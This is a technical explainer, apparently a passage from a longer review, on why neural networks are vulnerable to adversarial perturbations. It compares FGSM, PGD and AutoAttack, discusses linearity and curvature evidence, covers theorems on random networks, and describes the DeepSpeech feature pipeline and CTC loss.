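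The choice of loss matters as well as repetition. The iterative attack that only pushed images away from the correct label still left 25.9% of them correctly classified at ε = 16.

Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD show a similar gap. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 grey levels, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, FGSM caused 4.4% errors, while 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts caused 10.7%. Testing the MNIST network only with FGSM would have missed more than half of the errors that PGD caused.

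Mądry and colleagues also found that for smaller ε the loss is often "linear enough" for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. The first column of the table is compatible with this finding. The advantage of iterative attacks therefore does not refute the linear explanation for perturbations of one or two grey levels, such as the one that fooled GoogLeNet. But it shows that a single gradient can be a poor guide to the loss over a range of 16 grey levels, which is still a small change to a photograph.

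PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation either. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found many local maxima with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

### FGSM as a test of robustness

A successful attack shows that a model is fragile because it produces an adversarial example, but a failed attack does not show that the model is robust, since the attack may simply have been weak. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) therefore treats FGSM as a lower bound on attack strength, so a model that fails against it cannot meaningfully be called robust.

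High accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence that a network is robust. Mądry and colleagues cite Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7 in 2015. That figure reflects the weakness of the attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck.

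FGSM can miss adversarial examples that exist near an image because of gradient masking, in which the gradient at the original image points in a useless direction. Training on FGSM examples can cause this. FGSM can also fail because of rounding. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that if a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the computed gradient of the usual loss can be exactly zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the network's decisions. In one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and the model looked much less robust once Croce and Hein had scaled its scores down.

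Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise researchers never to use FGSM as the only attack. The group, which included Goodfellow, wrote that FGSM was a demonstration of the linearity of neural networks and was never meant as a strong test. They still consider it useful for checking other attacks, because an iterative attack should do more damage than FGSM's single step. If it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the evaluation.

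PGD can also overestimate robustness, because its fixed step size may not suit every model and because it normally uses the same loss as FGSM. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for a nearby decision boundary, and one queries the model without using gradients. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in this field.

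In 2025 and 2026 researchers still use FGSM, usually alongside a stronger attack. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a deliberately small study, reports both FGSM and PGD to avoid relying on one attack. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents FGSM as a foundation for adversarial testing but uses PGD for its main experiments. Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measures the robustness of small image networks with 20 steps of PGD and three random restarts. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) uses FGSM to reduce the computation needed for training, then measures the result with 10-step PGD and AutoAttack.

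*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) relies more heavily on FGSM, using it as the primary gradient-based test because it requires little more than one forward and one backward pass. The paper calls FGSM robustness "one attack surface, not the complete picture". Some of the models in the paper had been trained on FGSM examples, and a good FGSM score is hardest to trust for such models.

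## How nearly linear image classifiers are

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". This phrase combines two properties, large slope and low curvature, and a network can have either without the other. A network has a large slope if the absolute values of its input gradient have a large sum, so that a small step can raise the loss a lot. It has low curvature if the gradient stays roughly the same over the step, so that the loss rises about as much as a linear approximation predicts.

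### Slope and curvature

The first-order expansion behind FGSM leaves curvature out. With the next term added, the loss is approximately

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the input gradient and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its entry for pixels i and j is how fast the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. For an FGSM step, g·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so it is proportional to ε. The last term is proportional to ε², so curvature becomes negligible when ε is small enough.

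The linear explanation requires g·δ to be large enough to change the label at an ε where ½ δᵀHδ is still small by comparison. For the earlier pixel, whose change d adds 0.3d − 2d² to the loss, the two terms are 0.003 and −0.0002 at d = 0.01, so the slope predicts the change in loss well. At d = 0.15 the terms cancel. Whether this function is nearly linear therefore depends on the size of the step.

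The sign of the curvature also matters, because a loss that curves upwards along the step helps the attacker. A classifier's final softmax and logarithm curve the loss in this way. In the earlier 784-pixel linear model, the attack lowered the score from 5 to −4.8, which raised the loss from 0.007 to 4.81. The tangent plane predicts a rise of 0.066, less than a seventieth of the actual rise, even though the score is exactly linear and the attack is the best possible. The class scores before the softmax are therefore a fairer test of linearity than the loss.

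In a ReLU network, the Hessian of the scores is no help, because it is zero wherever it exists. The scores consist of flat pieces, and all the bending happens at the joins between them. What one can measure is how much the gradient changes between two points some distance apart. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use this inequality for a score f and a step u:

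|f(x + u) − f(x) − u·∇f(x)| ≤ ‖u‖ · max ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + v)‖

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for Euclidean length, and the maximum is over all steps v no longer than u. The left side is the error of the tangent plane, which must be small if the gradient changes by only a small fraction of its length anywhere within a distance ‖u‖ of the starting point.

Tanay and Griffin argued that the slope does not grow relative to the clean score as inputs are added. The best-known attempt to refute the linear explanation for deep networks is about curvature instead.

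### Every linear piece along a line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every linear piece of a network along a straight line between two inputs. Earlier researchers had sampled points along such lines and could miss changes between the samples.

ExactLine works through the network one layer at a time. A layer that only computes weighted sums turns a straight segment into another straight segment. At a ReLU layer, the input to each unit changes at a constant rate from Q to R along the segment, so it crosses zero at most once, a fraction −Q/(R − Q) of the way along. Sorting these fractions for all the units gives the joins. The layer's output is straight between neighbouring joins, and the algorithm passes each straight piece to the next layer.

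Their example is a tiny network that scores a loan application from the applicant's age a and income s, in thousands of dollars. It has two ReLUs, with inputs −1.7a + s + 3 and 2a − 1.3s + 3. Along the straight line from age 20 and $30,000 to age 30 and $50,000, the first ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2, crossing zero a third of the way along. The second's falls from 4 to −2, crossing zero two-thirds of the way along. The network therefore has three linear pieces on this line, which join at ages 23⅓ and 26⅔.

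The number of linear pieces can grow as dˡ for l layers of d ReLUs, but in practice most units do not switch on or off, and the algorithm usually took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It took over an hour on large ImageNet networks because of their max-pooling layers. The results below are for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a line from each test image to an FGSM copy that the network labelled differently, and another line from the same image to a copy with an equal amount of random noise. They then counted the pieces per unit of distance. For one photograph of a bird, which FGSM turned into a "cat", the density was 212.6 along the FGSM line and 129.5 along the random line. The median ratio between the two densities was as follows:

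| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| On PGD examples | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |

DiffAI is a training method that bounds a network's outputs over all allowed perturbations and trains the network to keep those bounds on the correct side of the decision boundary. The difference between the two directions is less consistent on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. For the ordinarily trained MNIST network, the lower quartile of the ratio was 0.99, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than the random one. On CIFAR-10 the lower quartile was 1.60.

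They also measured how much the slope changes by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every later piece on the way to the FGSM copy, giving longer pieces more weight. The mean error across all tested images was above 250%. Based on both results, they wrote that they had falsified "the fundamental assumption" behind the linear explanation.

### Many pieces can still make a nearly straight line

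Sotoudeh and Thakur used the piece counts to test the assumption that an image and its adversarial copy lie on the same linear piece. The linear explanation does not depend on this assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues described their own network's scores as piecewise linear along the line of attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the assumption to the 2014 paper, but they add that it is stronger than necessary, and the gradient only has to be "reasonably constant" along the line.

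How closely a tangent approximates a piecewise linear function depends on how much the slope changes, not on how many pieces there are. If a function has a hundred pieces whose slopes alternate between 0.99 and 1.01, the tangent at the start is never wrong by more than about 2% of the distance covered. A function with just two pieces of equal length, with slopes of 1 and −1, ends where it began, so the tangent is useless. In a network with 60,000 units, a single ReLU switching on or off usually changes the gradient very little. Wider networks tend to have more joins between pieces, but each join changes the gradient less.

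The large slope may even cause the extra joins along FGSM lines. Many pixel contributions that would mostly cancel in a random step add up in an FGSM step, so the FGSM step probably moves the units' inputs farther and pushes more of them across zero. The same ratios would appear in a network where each join hardly bends the line, so they are not enough to support Sotoudeh and Thakur's conclusion that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions.

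The gradient error is better evidence because it takes the size of the changes into account. If it is measured relative to the length of the gradient at the original image, a later gradient of the same length would have an error of 141% if it pointed in an unrelated direction and 200% if it pointed in the opposite direction. A mean above 250% then implies that the later gradients are on average more than 1.5 times as long as the first. The tangent plane at the original image therefore poorly describes such a network near the line.

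Even so, the score could be fairly linear along the attack direction, because its slope there depends only on the part of the gradient that points that way. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the gradient is 1 in every pixel, and farther along the line each derivative has shifted by 2.5 up or down at random. The gradient error is then 250%, but along the FGSM direction the shifts mostly cancel, and the slope has typically changed by only 70 out of 784, or 9%. The changes in a trained network are surely less random than this, but an average gradient error doesn't show how much they cancel. It can also be inflated by a few images where the initial gradient is very small. It would be better to report the change in slope along the line, which can be computed directly from ExactLine's output.

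The earlier comparison of single-step and iterative attacks on Inception v3 more directly tests how well the gradient at the original image predicts the effect of a perturbation. The two attacks did similar damage at 2 grey levels, but at 8 the iterative attack did far more. The perturbation in Sotoudeh and Thakur's bird example is 3%, which is about 8 grey levels if the percentage refers to the pixel range. Their networks were different and much smaller, but the two results are consistent. The gradient at the original image is a useful guide for a change of one or two grey levels but a bad one for a change of 8. Sotoudeh and Thakur have therefore refuted the idea that a network has a single flat piece around each image, and they have good evidence that the tangent plane is inaccurate for perturbations like theirs. This evidence doesn't affect the panda example, where the perturbation is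 less than one grey level in either direction.

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) supports the assumption of local linearity with pictures reproduced from earlier work on a CIFAR-10 network. Each picture shows the labels the network predicts in a small square around a random image, with the gradient direction along one axis and a random perpendicular direction along the other. The boundaries between labels are close to straight lines. This agrees with a finding Barati and colleagues cite, that adversarial examples fill dense regions of the input space rather than being isolated points.

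A straight boundary is weaker evidence of a linear score than it appears. The score (w·x)³, for example, has a flat boundary, but its slope is zero at the boundary and very large far from it. The pictures help explain why a step in roughly the right direction crosses the boundary, but they are not evidence that the tangent plane predicts the loss.

### Proofs for networks with random weights

The theoretical results that support near-linearity are about networks before training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues worked out how large the slope is when the weights are random, and later theorems show that the curvature is small enough for a single gradient step to produce an adversarial example.

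The simplest case is in Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has d inputs, k hidden units and one output whose sign is the label:

f(x) = (1/√k) · (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x))

The function ψ is the unit's response. The weights wᵢ come from a bell curve with variance 1/d, and each aᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If a typical input value has size 1, the input has length √d. For a smooth ψ, three quantities then decide the matter, apart from constants and logarithms:

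- The output f(x) has a size of about 1.
- The gradient has a length of about 1.
- The curvature in any direction is at most about 1/√d.

With 10,000 coordinates, the input has length 100. A step of length 1 along the gradient changes the output by about 1, which is roughly enough to flip the sign, and a somewhat longer step is nearly certain to flip it. Curvature contributes about ½ × 1² × 0.01 = 0.005. The attack therefore succeeds with a perturbation about 1% as long as the input, and the tangent plane predicts its effect almost perfectly. The function may be very complicated at distances comparable to the length of the input, but the attack doesn't require a perturbation that large.

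Bubeck and colleagues also prove this for ReLUs, provided the network has somewhat more hidden units than inputs but not exponentially many. For ReLUs, the fixed direction a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ works for any given input with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need the gradient at x. Similarly, one pattern fooled the logistic regression on almost every 3 and 7.

Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to deeper ReLU networks. Their main assumptions are:

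- All weights are independent draws from a bell curve, and every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the number of inputs grows.
- The narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. It is enough if the width of each layer is at most some fixed power of the width of any other.

For any fixed non-zero input x, a step along the gradient then flips the sign of the output with high probability, and the step's length relative to the input shrinks as 1/√d. The proof bounds how much the gradient can change within a large ball around x. ReLU networks have joins between linear pieces everywhere, so the gradient can jump over arbitrarily short distances, but these jumps matter less as the layers widen. In theory too, a function with many closely packed linear pieces can still be nearly linear.

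Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so perturbing the input barely changes the output.

The theorem describes a limit and does not cover any network anyone could build. The proof requires the width of the narrowest layer to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer, equal widths and the proof's unspecified constant set to 1, each layer would need about 10⁷⁸⁰ units. Proofs of this kind often have constants larger than necessary, and Bubeck and colleagues report experiments on deeper random networks that support the same conclusion at realistic sizes.

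Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any response function, including ones with kinks. They could do so because they prove only that the network is approximately linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction around x. This is enough for an attack, as the example with the 250% gradient error illustrates.

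The difficulty in Montanari and Wu's proof is that the direction of the step depends on the same random weights as the function. The gradient depends on which units are active at x, and this depends on the first layer's weights only through the weighted sums for x. Because the weights are drawn from a bell curve, the part of them that acts on directions perpendicular to x is independent of those sums. Montanari and Wu can therefore treat that part as freshly drawn and calculate the distribution of the output at the end of the step. They caution that a deeper random function is rougher, so it may have adversarial examples nearby that a single gradient step doesn't find.

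Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. The theorems show that a large slope and low curvature occur together in typical untrained networks, so the combination doesn't depend on a fault in training. But the labels of an untrained network are arbitrary, and training can change both slope and curvature. Bartlett and colleagues say it remains to be determined whether trained networks keep this nearly linear behaviour.

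Montanari and Wu mention one theorem about trained ReLU networks with two layers of weights. It shows that these networks are not robust if training fits every example perfectly and there are at most about √d examples. For MNIST, √d is 28, but the training set has 60,000 examples.

The theorems also limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so the attacker follows the gradient rather than its signs. This difference matters less, since Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that rotating an image by a small angle towards the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples. For trained image networks, the measurements of pieces, gradients and repeated steps should count as stronger evidence than the theorems.

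### Why robust networks are more linear

Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust training reduced the number of pieces along FGSM lines in three of four comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained network had a median of 3.4 times as many pieces as the DiffAI network and 1.5 times as many as the one trained on PGD examples. Their headline figure of up to five times fewer pieces corresponds to the upper quartile for DiffAI, 4.94. On MNIST, the ratio was 3.05 for DiffAI but 0.88 for PGD, so the PGD-trained network had slightly more pieces than the ordinary one.

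The finding that robust networks are more linear doesn't contradict the claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear, since slope and curvature are separate properties. A constant function is perfectly linear, and no attack can change its output. The logistic regression on 3s and 7s also has a perfectly linear score, but its slope isn't zero, and FGSM fooled it 99% of the time. Counting pieces doesn't measure slope, so the networks that this experiment found "more linear" may simply be flatter.

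Training on PGD examples should reduce both properties, because it lowers the highest loss that an iterative attack can find anywhere within ε. A small gradient at the original image doesn't guarantee that this loss is low. Suppose that changing one pixel by d adds 50d² to the loss. The slope at d = 0 is zero, so FGSM doesn't change the pixel, but at d = 0.25 the loss is 3.1 higher, and PGD will find this increase if it starts from a random point nearby. Training only on FGSM examples can produce networks with curvature that FGSM misses, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

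A developer might deliberately make a network more linear because, when curvature is low, a small gradient at the training image guarantees a small rise in the loss over the whole allowed range. Low curvature alone does not make a network robust, but *A Game Theoretic Analysis* points to two studies that improved robustness by promoting local linearity.

DiffAI probably removes joins for another reason too. A ReLU that might switch within the allowed range loosens the computed bounds, so training tends to keep units on one side of zero. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something else causes both.

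Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, found a related pattern in how image networks represent videos. They measured the angle by which a network's internal representation turned from one frame to the next. Adversarially trained networks followed straighter paths than ordinary ones. Among CIFAR-10 networks, those with the straightest paths were also the most accurate under one of the AutoAttack attacks. But networks that resist other kinds of image corruption did not straighten the videos, and adversarial training did not have the same effect in networks for tasks such as segmentation, which assigns a label to each pixel. The experiment used natural changes between video frames, so it does not measure how the loss curves within ε of an image.

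### Why the slope is large in the first place

Slope and curvature describe how a small perturbation changes a network's output, but they don't explain why training leaves a large slope in directions that mean nothing to a person, or why different networks have similar weaknesses. The main rival explanations address these questions, and most are compatible with networks being fairly linear.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the cause lies in the data. In Montanari and Wu's summary, images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that a normally trained classifier uses because they help predict the label, but that an imperceptible perturbation can change greatly. The 10,000 weak clues in the earlier linear example were non-robust features.

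Non-robust features account for transfer better than linearity does. According to Barati and colleagues, the linear explanation of transfer assumes that different networks all approach the same optimal linear classifier, which is hard to believe of deep networks with different architectures. If the useful but fragile patterns are in the images, learning them helps any network trained on similar images, and a perturbation that imitates the patterns of a particular class should push several networks towards the same wrong label. Montanari and Wu see no conflict between non-robust features and approximate linearity, although Ilyas and colleagues also stress that robust features exist alongside the fragile ones. Non-robust features can't be the whole explanation, however, because random networks have adversarial examples without having learned any features.

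Another explanation is concentration of measure, a geometric effect in spaces with many dimensions. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so its length is typically about 100. If a classifier gives some label to 1% of the inputs, then at least 99% of all inputs lie within a distance of 4.7 of a point with that label. This holds however nonlinear the classifier is, whereas the linear explanation predicts nothing about strongly nonlinear models.

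Montanari and Wu point out that this argument doesn't explain why a single gradient step finds adversarial examples, even if they are everywhere. The argument also depends on how the inputs are distributed, and the pixels of a photograph are nothing like independent draws from a bell curve. If it did apply to photographs, it would apply to human vision as well, since it holds regardless of how the classifier works.

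Another hypothesis is that adversarial examples exploit superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Because the features share neurons, their directions overlap slightly. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the direction for "gibbon" by 0.1. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.1, with the right signs, changes the network's measure of "gibbon" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if the gibbon feature itself had appeared. Small effects add up as they do in a linear model, but across internal features instead of pixels.

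Superposition would explain why a perturbation that looks like meaningless texture, and nothing like a gibbon, can make a network confidently answer "gibbon". It would also explain why an accurate network keeps this weakness, since only a few features are active at once on ordinary images and overlapping features therefore rarely interfere. If the hypothesis is right, a network with enough neurons to keep its features separate should be harder to fool. But adversarial examples do not require superposition, because the logistic regression on 3s and 7s can also be fooled and has no hidden neurons for features to share.

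## From waveform to transcript: features, network and CTC

An image classifier's network works directly on the pixels. In a speech recogniser like the one Carlini and Wagner attacked, a fixed signal-processing routine first turns the waveform into a description of its spectrum. The network processes this description, and its output goes into a loss that sums over an enormous number of possible alignments between text and sound. The input gradient passes through all these stages, and any nonlinear stage can shorten the range over which the gradient accurately predicts changes in the loss.

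Two related systems share the name. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, described the original, from the Chinese search company Baidu. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, later built an open-source recogniser on the same plan and called it DeepSpeech. One second of audio enters Mozilla's version as 16,000 samples, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, and passes through these stages:

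| Stage | Output for one second | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting into frames | 50 frames of 400 samples | Yes |
| Windowing | 50 × 400 samples | Yes |
| Fourier transform | 50 × 201 complex numbers | Yes |
| Squared magnitude | 50 × 201 powers | No |
| Mel weighting | 50 × 26 band energies | Yes |
| Logarithm | 50 × 26 log energies | No |
| Cosine transform | 50 × 26 coefficients (MFCCs) | Yes |
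| Three ReLU layers | 50 × 2,048 values | Piecewise |
| Recurrent layer (LSTM) | 50 × 2,048 values | No |
| One more ReLU layer | 50 × 2,048 values | Piecewise |
| Output layer with softmax | 50 × 29 probabilities | No |
| CTC loss | One number | No |

A stage is "linear" here if it only takes weighted sums with fixed weights, perhaps adding fixed constants, so a perturbation has the same effect on its output whatever sound it is added to. The sizes are for 25-millisecond frames that start every 20 milliseconds, and they vary somewhat between versions.

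### From samples to MFCCs

The routine copies 400 samples into each frame and starts each new frame 320 samples after the start of the previous one, so neighbouring frames share 80 samples. Most recognisers then multiply each frame by a fixed curve that tapers towards the ends, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies that were not in the sound.

The Fourier transform compares the frame with a sine and a cosine at each of 201 frequencies, from 0 to 8,000 Hz in steps of 40 Hz. The result at each frequency is a complex number X, whose length gives the strength of that frequency and whose angle gives its phase. The sines and cosines act as fixed weights, so if D is the transform of the perturbation, the transform of the altered frame is X + D.

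The next stage keeps only the squared length:

|X + D|² = |X|² + 2 Re(X̄D) + |D|²

Only the middle term is proportional to the perturbation. If X is 100 and D is 5, the three terms are 10,000, 1,000 and 25, so the linear term accounts for nearly all of the change. If X is 2, they are 4, 20 and 25, and the linear term accounts for less than half. This stage is therefore nearly linear only when the perturbation is quiet compared with the speech at the same frequency.

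Mel weighting combines the 201 powers into 26 overlapping bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, which roughly matches how finely people distinguish pitch. The routine takes the logarithm of each band's energy, and the cosine transform turns the 26 logarithms into 26 weighted sums called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The first few coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and developers may discard the others.

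Baidu's system used different features, the logarithms of the energy in 80 or 160 evenly spaced frequency bands, without mel spacing or a cosine transform. This hardly matters for the question of linearity, because the stages Baidu left out or changed are linear, and both systems include the square and the logarithm.

The number of audio samples overstates how many independent ways a small perturbation can affect the network. A second of sound has 16,000 samples, but the network receives only 50 × 26 = 1,300 numbers computed from them. For small perturbations, at least 14,700 of the 16,000 independent directions in which the waveform could move therefore have no effect on the network. The gradient has no component in those directions, but the fast gradient sign method generally puts some of the perturbation into them because it keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries.

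### Quiet bands and the logarithm

Suppose a band contains a single frequency of strength A. Its log energy is ln A², or 2 ln A, which has a slope of 2/A. The slope is 0.002 for a loud band with A = 1,000 and 2 for a quiet band with A = 1, so the same small change to the waveform moves the quiet band's feature a thousand times as far.

The range over which that slope is accurate shrinks by the same factor:

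| Strength A | Change in A | Change predicted by the slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +10 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 1,000 | −10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 1 | +10 | +20 | +4.8 |
| 1 | −10 | −20 | +4.4 |

In the last row, subtracting 10 from a tone of strength 1 leaves the same tone, inverted, with strength 9. The band gets louder, although based on the slope it should almost vanish. An attacker who tries to quiet this band with one large step along the gradient therefore makes it louder.

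So the features that react most strongly to a tiny perturbation are also those whose gradient is valid over the shortest distance. A perturbation much quieter than the speech can still be louder than a pause between words or the high frequencies of a vowel. The resulting curvature in the loss depends on how heavily the trained network weights its quiet bands, which we can't determine from the formula for the logarithm.

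Developers often add a small constant c before taking the logarithm, to avoid a logarithm of zero. The slope of ln(A² + c) is 2A/(A² + c), which is at most 1/√c. The slope is zero only in complete silence, where the gradient gives the attacker no direction.

The logarithm is useful because doubling the volume of a recording then adds the same amount, ln 4 or about 1.39, to every log energy. The cosine transform collects that shift in a single coefficient, so the other coefficients describe the sound regardless of its volume.

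One can still compute a gradient through both the square and the logarithm. Carlini and Wagner note that earlier researchers had difficulty optimising through this preprocessing, but they differentiated through all of it, from the loss back to the audio samples.

### The recurrent network

For each frame, the network receives the 26 coefficients of that frame and of the nine frames on each side, according to *Geometric Constants*, a page of Mozilla's DeepSpeech documentation. These 19 × 26 = 494 numbers cover 385 milliseconds of sound.

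Three ordinary layers come first. Their units compute

g(z) = min(max(0, z), 20),

a ReLU with a ceiling. Hannun and colleagues added the ceiling to keep values in the recurrent layer from exploding, and report that units rarely reach it. Up to this point the network is piecewise linear in its features, like the image networks discussed earlier.

The fourth layer is recurrent, which means that its output at one frame is part of its input at the next. In Baidu's design,

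hₜ = g(W uₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + b),

where uₜ is the third layer's output at frame t, and W and R are tables of weights. Another set of units runs through the recording backwards, and the fifth layer receives the sum of the two. Each of the 50 outputs can therefore depend on every one of the 16,000 samples. Baidu's network stays piecewise linear in its features all the way to the softmax, though a signal that crosses the whole second passes through the table R about 50 times.

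Mozilla used LSTM units instead. Mozilla's *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate* (2017) describes the first release, in which the LSTM layer ran in both directions; later versions run it only forwards. An LSTM stores a value cₜ and updates it at every frame:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ

Here zₜ is the new candidate value, and the gates fₜ and iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old value the unit keeps and how much of the new one it adds. This would be a weighted sum if the gates were constant, but they also depend on the input, so a perturbation changes both factors in each product.

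These products compound over many frames. If fₜ is 0.95 in every frame, a value that entered 50 frames ago survives at 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7% of its original size. Suppose a perturbation raises every gate to 0.97. A linear estimate from the slope at 0.95 gives a surviving share of 15.8%, but the actual share is 21.8%. Small changes in each gate can therefore make the result noticeably nonlinear.

Hannun and colleagues left LSTMs out of Baidu's system to keep it fast, since gates take extra computation at every step. Carlini and Wagner attribute nonlinearity in Mozilla's recogniser to the MFCCs and the many rounds of LSTMs, but they did not test the two separately. Comparing Mozilla's recogniser with a network that uses the same MFCCs and Baidu's plain recurrent layer would show how much of the nonlinearity comes from the gates.

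### Learning the features from the waveform

Newer recognisers often have no fixed spectral routine. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) studied two of these, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. Such models are self-supervised, meaning they learn general features of speech from recordings without transcripts. A developer can then add an output layer that converts the features into text.

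In wav2vec 2.0, convolutional layers slide learned filters along the raw waveform and shorten it to a much smaller number of frames. The base model then has 12 transformer layers, which combine information from different frames through a mechanism called attention. For each frame t, attention computes a weighted average over all frames s:

outputₜ = Σₛ aₜₛvₛ, with aₜₛ proportional to exp(qₜ·kₛ)

The vectors q, k and v are weighted sums of the frames' current values. With fixed weights aₜₛ the output would be linear in those values, but a perturbation also changes the weights. If a frame attends to two others and the products qₜ·kₛ are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a perturbation moves both products to 1, the weights become 0.5 and 0.5, and the output is a different mixture of the vectors v, even if those vectors have not changed.

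Transformers also normalise each frame by dividing its values by their spread. Like the logarithm, this gives a fixed change a larger effect where the values are small.

Learned features thus remove the square and logarithm of the MFCC routine, but the recogniser is still nonlinear. We would have to measure whether its loss curves more or less than DeepSpeech's over an attack of a given size. The attacks by Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues recompute the gradient 300 times, so we cannot infer from them how far a single gradient is accurate.

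The output end has changed less. Like DeepSpeech, the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 turns each frame's values into scores, applies a softmax and computes the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. Other current recognisers, including those built on large language models, generate the text one piece at a time and do not need CTC, so the rest of this section does not apply to them.

### Blanks and alignments

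A transcript gives the words of a recording but not when each letter occurs, while the usual classification loss needs a correct label for every frame. Labelling 50 frames a second by hand would take far too long for thousands of hours of speech. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (CTC; Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) avoids this labelling by counting every possible timing of the transcript as correct.

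For English, DeepSpeech has 29 output symbols: 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a blank, which stands for "no character here". An alignment assigns one symbol to every frame. CTC turns an alignment into a transcript by merging each run of identical symbols into one and then deleting the blanks. With "–" for the blank, both "c c – a t t" and "– c a a – t" collapse to "cat".

The blank also makes double letters possible. "h e l – l o" collapses to "hello", but "h e l l – o" collapses to "helo", because CTC merges the neighbouring l's before deleting the blank. A transcript therefore needs at least one frame for each character and one more for the blank inside each double letter.

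CTC computes the probability of an alignment by multiplying the probabilities of its symbols in each frame. This assumes that, given the recording, the symbol in one frame is independent of the symbols in the others. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, illustrates this limitation with a speaker who says "triple A". Both "triple A" and "AAA" are good transcripts, but a CTC network cannot make the second letter depend on whether the first was "t" or "A".

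The probability of a transcript is the sum over all its alignments, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

J = −ln Σ (y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … · y_T(π_T))

Here π is an alignment that collapses to the transcript, T is the number of frames, and yₜ(k) is the network's probability for symbol k in frame t.

Take a recording of two frames and an alphabet of a, b and the blank. Suppose the network gives these symbols probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in frame 1, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in frame 2. There are nine alignments:

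| Transcript | Alignments | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | a a (0.30), a – (0.18), – a (0.15) | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| "ab" | a b (0.12) | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| "b" | b b (0.02), b – (0.03), – b (0.06) | 0.11 | 2.21 |
| empty | – – (0.09) | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| "ba" | b a (0.05) | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The transcript "aa" is impossible here because it needs three frames.

### Adding up the alignments

Listing every alignment is feasible for two frames but not for a real recording. For a transcript of U characters without double letters and a recording of T frames, Hannun gives the number of alignments as the binomial coefficient T + U choose T − U. With 15 characters in 50 frames, about one second of speech, that is 65 choose 35, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁸.

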